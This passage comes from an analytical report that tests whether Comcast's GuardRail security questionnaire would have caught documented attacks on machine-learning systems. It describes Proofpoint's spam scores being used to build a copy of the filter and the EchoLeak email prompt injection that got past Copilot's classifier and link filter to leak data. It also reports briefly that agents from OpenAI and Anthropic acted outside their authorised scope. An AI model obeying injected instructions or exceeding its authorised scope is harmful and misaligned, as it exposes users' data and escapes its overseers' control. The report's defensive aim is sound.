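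*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) provides more relevant evidence on language models as respondents. Models assessed software vulnerabilities by answering a fixed set of questions, and a decision tree turned their answers into a recommended severity level, much as gating answers determine which questions a team receives. The researchers compared the results with reference assessments, counting those that were too severe as false positives and those that weren't severe enough as false negatives.

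Every model produced more false positives than false negatives. Gemini had the most correct results, but also the most false negatives. The most accurate model may therefore not be the safest choice for a security review. If a model exaggerates a risk, the reviewer loses some time, but if it understates one, she may never look at the problem. An organisation should compare false negatives as well as overall accuracy before choosing a model.

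In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had language models sort threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories. They compared general models of various sizes with versions adapted to the field. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and not enough for reliable threat modelling. Some outputs weren't valid answers. Even good results wouldn't have settled whether models can replace a reviewer, because assigning a threat to a category is easier to check than finding a threat that nobody has mentioned.

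Researchers have started to compare such tools directly with people. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* mentions a benchmark with both expert and novice analysts. Including novices is useful because a company without security staff may have to choose between a language model and a developer who has never modelled a threat. A tool that does worse than an expert could still do better than that developer.

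The safest way to use a model for GuardRail would probably be to have it answer the questions separately from the product team. The reviewer could then follow up wherever the answers differ. A model with access to the code might detect that the nightly job trains on users' reports, although the team answered that the filter doesn't learn continuously. The code wouldn't show that the bicycle shop's two contractors are leaving in March. And if the model and the team relied on the same outdated diagram, both could give the same wrong answer.

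### How far the results carry over

GuardRail's respondents are developers, and most developers, like the participants in these experiments, aren't security specialists. But the students in the experiments learn about a system from a description and have little reason to hide its faults. Developers know their own system much better, which should help them, but they may be reluctant to report faults that could delay its launch. These differences could raise or lower recall, so a figure from a classroom isn't a reliable estimate for a company.

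The samples are also too small for precise conclusions. Four of seven people found all the relevant threats with ThreatFinderAI. Even if the seven were a random sample of likely users, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 18% to 90%. The systems were also simpler than many real products. Wäspi's two systems were fictional, and each fitted on one diagram. A threat that depends on an arrangement between several departments, such as who approves new training data, may be harder to find in a real company than in an exercise.

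The tasks also differ. Most participants looked through a list of threats and decided which applied, while GuardRail's respondents answer questions about their system, often without seeing the threat behind a question. FRAME is closer to GuardRail in form, but its software interprets the answers. In Comcast's process, a threat-modelling team interprets them and can notice threats that the developer missed. If the developer in the earlier example found nine of 20 threats and the reviewer found another four, recall would rise from 45% to 65%. Recall therefore needs to be measured both before and after the review, to show how well the whole process works and how much of the result depends on the reviewer.

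No published trial seems to have tested whether sorting questions by component or layering them helps. The case study by Tuma and colleagues gives some reason to think organisation matters, but they varied the point at which people considered risk, not the grouping of questions. The experiment with general and domain-specific catalogues is the closest evidence on layering, and it found no difference in results. But both catalogues were complete lists for their purpose, so the experiment couldn't show how much harm a wrong gating answer does.

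A fairly simple trial could separate these effects. Researchers would give developers the same 57 questions about a test application with known flaws. Some would get the questions sorted by component and others in random order. Within each group, half would answer every question, while the other half would answer the gating questions first and then see only the sets their answers opened. A fifth group would work without a list. Comparing precision, recall and time taken would show whether the headings help and how many flaws people miss because of wrong gating answers.

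## Whether the questions would have caught real attacks

Documented attacks offer a test of coverage that needs no volunteers. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the attack.
2. Name the component where it began.
3. Find the question that would have raised it.
4. Judge whether an honest answer would have led to a fix.

Comcast hasn't published a comparison like this for GuardRail, so the matches and verdicts here are original analysis, and another reviewer might reach different ones. The main danger is hindsight, because someone who knows how an attack worked will see hints of it in questions that would have meant nothing to the team at the time. One precaution is to write down what an honest developer would have answered the day before the attack and judge only that answer.

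The comparison uses the baseline set of questions. Some of the systems would also get the 19 questions for applications that interact with users, which might close some of the gaps.

### Proofpoint's exposed scores

Proofpoint Email Protection screens a company's incoming mail. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the system gave each word in an email a numerical score based on several variables. If the email's overall score was too low, the system labelled it as spam.

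The product also put scores in the email's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect the scores, build a copy of the model, and learn from the copy how to write emails that the real filter would score well. (A CVE is an entry in a public list of known vulnerabilities.) The flaw affected the product up to 8 September 2019. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which is based on the case study in MITRE ATLAS, classes the attack as an exercise. Researchers at the company Silent Break Security got malicious emails past the live system.

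A simplified filter shows why the scores were so useful. Suppose an email's score is the sum of a weight for each word in it:

S = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

If one email scores 71, and the same email with the word "meeting" added scores 76, then "meeting" has a weight of 5. Somebody who saw only that the filter delivered both emails would have learned nothing from the change. With scores, an attacker could work out the weights of 1,000 words from about 1,000 suitably varied emails. Proofpoint's real filter was more complicated, so the researchers trained an approximate copy. A limit on queries might not have helped much, because anyone with a collection of mail that had passed through the filter already had scored training examples.

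The copy also lets an attacker practise in private. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes stolen models as safe "training ranges" where attackers can look for weaknesses before they target the original. Proofpoint might notice an attacker sending it thousands of strange emails, but it couldn't see emails sent to the attacker's own copy.

The attack began with the scores that the system output. Two of Comcast's baseline questions could have helped identify it.

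The more direct question, in the model group, is whether the team has tested what somebody without the source code could learn about the training data or the algorithm. The answer would probably have been no. That would have revealed a missing test, but almost none of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested their models against attacks either, so nearly every team would give the same answer. A reviewer would still have had to ask what outsiders could see, and somebody would have had to remember the headers.

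The other question is whether the team has tested if the output shows information beyond its intended scope. Scores go beyond the filter's job of delivering or blocking mail, but a team that included them on purpose, to help administrators find out why the filter blocked a message, could honestly say they were within scope.

Comcast asks whether output can be "saved outside the application" as a follow-up to its question about sensitive information on a person. The follow-up would have been useful here, because the scores left the application with every message. But a word's weight in a spam filter isn't personal information, so the team would have had no reason to continue to it.

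The baseline set would probably have caught this attack if the reviewer had followed up on the missing test. Keeping the scores out of mail that outsiders can read would have been a simple fix. An attacker could still have learned something from which emails got through, but much more slowly.

This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the people who wrote the questions may have known about this case. Comcast created GuardRail's repository in October 2023, more than three years after the CVE was published, and MITRE ATLAS is one of the questionnaire's ten sources.

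The official records would also do little to help a reviewer recognise the problem. NIST files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for software that compares two things wrongly. AVID files it under adversarial examples and the deployment stage, which describes how the attack ended but not the leak that made it possible. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as 3.7 out of 10 (low) on the newer version of the usual scale and 4.3 (medium) on the older one.

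### One email to Microsoft's Copilot

An attack discovered after Comcast published its questions is a fairer test of them. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs reported a vulnerability called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June.

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker without an account could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email containing an indirect prompt injection. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, then past a safeguard that removes suspicious links from Copilot's answers. Microsoft's advisory calls the flaw "AI command injection". The Hacker News, in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data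 Without User Interaction* (2025), gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

None of GuardRail's four components covers the email that began this attack. Copilot read the email only while answering a question, so it wasn't training data, and it wasn't source code, output or hardware either. Comcast's questions about the origin, completeness and recovery of data would not have covered the email.

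The question about output beyond its intended scope looks more promising, but it could still have missed the attack. Copilot draws on material that its user is already allowed to see, so a tester who logged in as an employee, asked for summaries and checked them for other people's secrets could have found nothing wrong. The attack sent information that was in scope to a stranger.

Comcast's question about sensitive output comes closest to catching this attack. Copilot's output can carry sensitive information about a person, so this team would have reached the follow-up about saving it outside the application. Most developers would take that to mean copying text or exporting a file. A reviewer who knew about this kind of attack might also have asked about links, since a web address can contain stolen data. But catching the attack that way would have depended more on the reviewer's knowledge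 than on the question.

The baseline question for generative AI is about incorrect prompts, but it applies only when the model "self learns", so the team could have skipped it. Comcast's explanation mentions guardrails that reject unexpected data, and Microsoft had one, a classifier for injected instructions. The team could have truthfully answered yes, and the attack would still have worked.

The baseline set would therefore have missed EchoLeak. Asking whether the team had a defence against prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because Microsoft knew about the threat and had built two defences. A better question is what an attacker could do if every filter failed. This resembles the question proposed earlier for agents, about whether a model can both read private data and send something out. That question would have found EchoLeak, but it was written after EchoLeak, so this isn't evidence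 that it would find attacks in advance.

However, Comcast could have anticipated this by 2025. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the ordinary version, hidden instructions make the model put private data into a link's address, and the attacker receives the data when the user clicks. He again blames the "lethal trifecta".

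### Malicious models and autonomous agents

Attackers can also get in through files that developers download. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, looked for vulnerabilities in 854 repositories of machine-learning software. They list pickle and joblib among the most severe dependencies behind the vulnerabilities they found. Developers use both to save Python objects, including trained models, as files. Loading such a file can run code hidden in it without the developer knowing.

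Suppose the developers of the email service download a free model that sorts messages by topic, and its file contains code that copies their passwords. Comcast asks whether the team has documented all third-party dependencies in code "for security". A careful team would list the model's publisher, its version and a checksum. If somebody later discovered the malicious code, the team could find out within minutes whether it had used that file. But the list wouldn't have stopped the code from running, because the checksum only proves that the team has the same file as everybody else, not that the file is safe.

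Comcast could improve this question by asking how the team would stop a bad file from doing damage. Good answers would include using a file format that can't carry code, and opening new models on a machine that stores no passwords and can't reach the company's network, though neither would help against a backdoor in the weights.

Autonomous agents are even harder to fit into the baseline set. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without constant human oversight. The researchers matched its behaviour to techniques in ATLAS, drew the sequence of an attack, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Anyone adding questions to a list could use the same approach, because a question about a chokepoint would be relevant to several attacks.

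Some failures involve no outside attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Comcast's baseline questions wouldn't have raised this risk, because none of them covers what a model is authorised to do.

### The cases side by side

Three attacks described earlier can also be compared with the questions. Attackers tried to train Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of emails. Workers at a partner company, who felt threatened by automation, sabotaged the labelling of training data. And attackers cropped, masked or blurred images to get phishing pages past a detector.

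| Case | Where it began | Set | Closest question | Would an honest answer have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail poisoning | Data | Baseline | Does someone review changes before they enter the training data? | Probably, if the team counts incoming mail as a change |
| Sabotaged labels | Data | Baseline | Has the team tested whether data can be mislabelled without its knowledge? | Yes |
| Proofpoint | Output | Baseline | Has the team tested what outsiders can learn about the algorithm? | Probably, if the reviewer follows up |
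| Malicious model file (invented) | Model | Baseline | Has the team documented third-party dependencies? | Partly; it helps after the attack |
| Altered phishing pages | No component | Baseline | Has the team tested the model on realistic data and recorded anomalies? | Partly |
| EchoLeak | No component | Gap in baseline | Can sensitive output leave the application? | No |
| Agents outside their authorised scope | No component | Gap in baseline | None | No |

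The sabotaged labels are the best match. The team would have learned from a failed test that a resentful worker could mislabel data unnoticed, without having to guess who might want to.

The phishing case is less clear. Cropped images are realistic data, since real attackers used them, but a team that had never seen the trick probably wouldn't have included them in its tests. Recording anomalies is more useful. Researchers found the altered images among samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, so a team that kept and reviewed such samples could have found the attack too. But Comcast asks about anomalies only as part of testing before deployment, when there might be no attackers yet.

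The baseline set is best at catching attacks that change the training data, and worst when the attacker supplies something that the finished model reads or when the model can act. This is because Comcast defines data as only what a model trains on. Of the two flaws with a published severity score, the baseline set would probably have caught the milder one, Proofpoint's (3.7), and missed EchoLeak (9.3).

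The table can't provide a figure for coverage because these seven cases aren't a random sample of attacks, and one of them is invented. A selection with more cases involving poisoning or agents would make the same questionnaire look much better or much worse.

### Where attacks enter in larger collections

A large collection of attacks might show which parts of a questionnaire matter most. The best-known collection, MITRE ATLAS, is growing quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies and 66 techniques in the September release. By November it had 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI that cites MITRE's changelog. MITRE has added more material since.

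Those totals don't show how often attacks begin in the data, the model, the output or the infrastructure. ATLAS sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point, such as gaining access to the model or preparing the attack. One case can involve several tactics. The Proofpoint case has five steps and five techniques, so a count of techniques would include it five times, although the leak happened in only one place.

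Some of the case studies describe crimes, and others, like Proofpoint, describe exercises. Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence that it works, starting with "feasible", which means it has worked in research or an academic setting. A company with little time could start with the techniques that have stronger evidence, but it shouldn't ignore the rest, because attackers can also read research papers.

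Tidjon and Khomh came closer to measuring where attacks enter. They studied 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and published research, and found that the most targeted phases were testing, inference (when a finished model is in use), training and data collection. These phases cover most of a model's life, so the finding gives little reason to drop any part of a questionnaire. It also suggests that a questionnaire focused on training data will miss many attacks.

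The study is useful mainly as history. Convolutional neural networks, which are mostly used for images, were among the most targeted models, and a study of today's attacks would probably find many more attacks on language models. Only 15 of the scenarios came from ATLAS, while 60 came from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research papers. (These add up to 88, one fewer than the stated total.) Tidjon and Khomh also used the incidents and papers to look for threats that ATLAS didn't yet include. A questionnaire based on ATLAS would miss any threats that ATLAS lacked when the questionnaire was written.

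Their results for software have probably aged better. The most frequent vulnerabilities in the repositories were denial of service and buffer overflow, an old error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. TensorFlow was among the repositories with the most prominent vulnerabilities. Questions about poisoning or extraction wouldn't reveal these flaws, but an ordinary security review should, which supports Comcast's decision to do the ordinary review first. A vulnerability in a repository isn't proof of an attack, though, so these counts can't be added to the 89 scenarios.

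Reading every ATLAS case study and recording the component where the attack began would give a better answer. At twenty minutes each, 42 cases would take 14 hours. Two people should do it separately, because they would often disagree about cases like EchoLeak, and each disagreement would show where the definitions of the components need revising.

### Comcast's unfinished mapping

In an open proposal in GuardRail's repository, Comcast invites volunteers to collect CVEs for machine-learning systems, link each one to a type of attack, and link the attacks to the relevant questions. Where no question fits, volunteers may suggest new categories of threat or better wording. According to the proposal, the lack of such links limits how well GuardRail works for threat modelling.

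Progress on the mapping has been slow. In February 2025, the GuardRail roadmap marked both halves as "To Do", with no developer assigned. Comcast updated the repository on 28 August 2025, but the proposal was still open on 13 January 2026. Its labels include "good first issue", which marks tasks suited to newcomers. That might be true of collecting the CVEs, but deciding whether an honest answer would have exposed EchoLeak takes experience.

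CVEs are also a narrow source of attacks. NVIDIA argues that most attacks on models shouldn't get a CVE, because any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction, inference, adversarial queries or poisoning. It would reserve CVEs for separate weaknesses that somebody can fix. NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has an interest in keeping the number of CVEs down, but the distinction is sensible. Proofpoint could remove scores from headers and Microsoft could change how Copilot handles links, so a CVE made sense for both. A CVE would make little sense for sabotage by a partner's employees, which is a problem with how one company organised its work. A mapping built only from CVEs would contain many product flaws and very little poisoning, the threat that Comcast's baseline set covers best. Adding ATLAS's case studies would partly correct this.

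The roadmap also includes a plan to answer some questions partly with automated tools that test a model's resistance to attack. Many baseline questions ask whether the team has run a test, so the tools would replace a "yes" with a test result. In May, MITRE (2026) described software that could help. It imitates attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and MITRE said it planned to release the code publicly. If Comcast linked its questions to attacks like these, a reviewer who doubted an answer about a chatbot could run the attack to check it.
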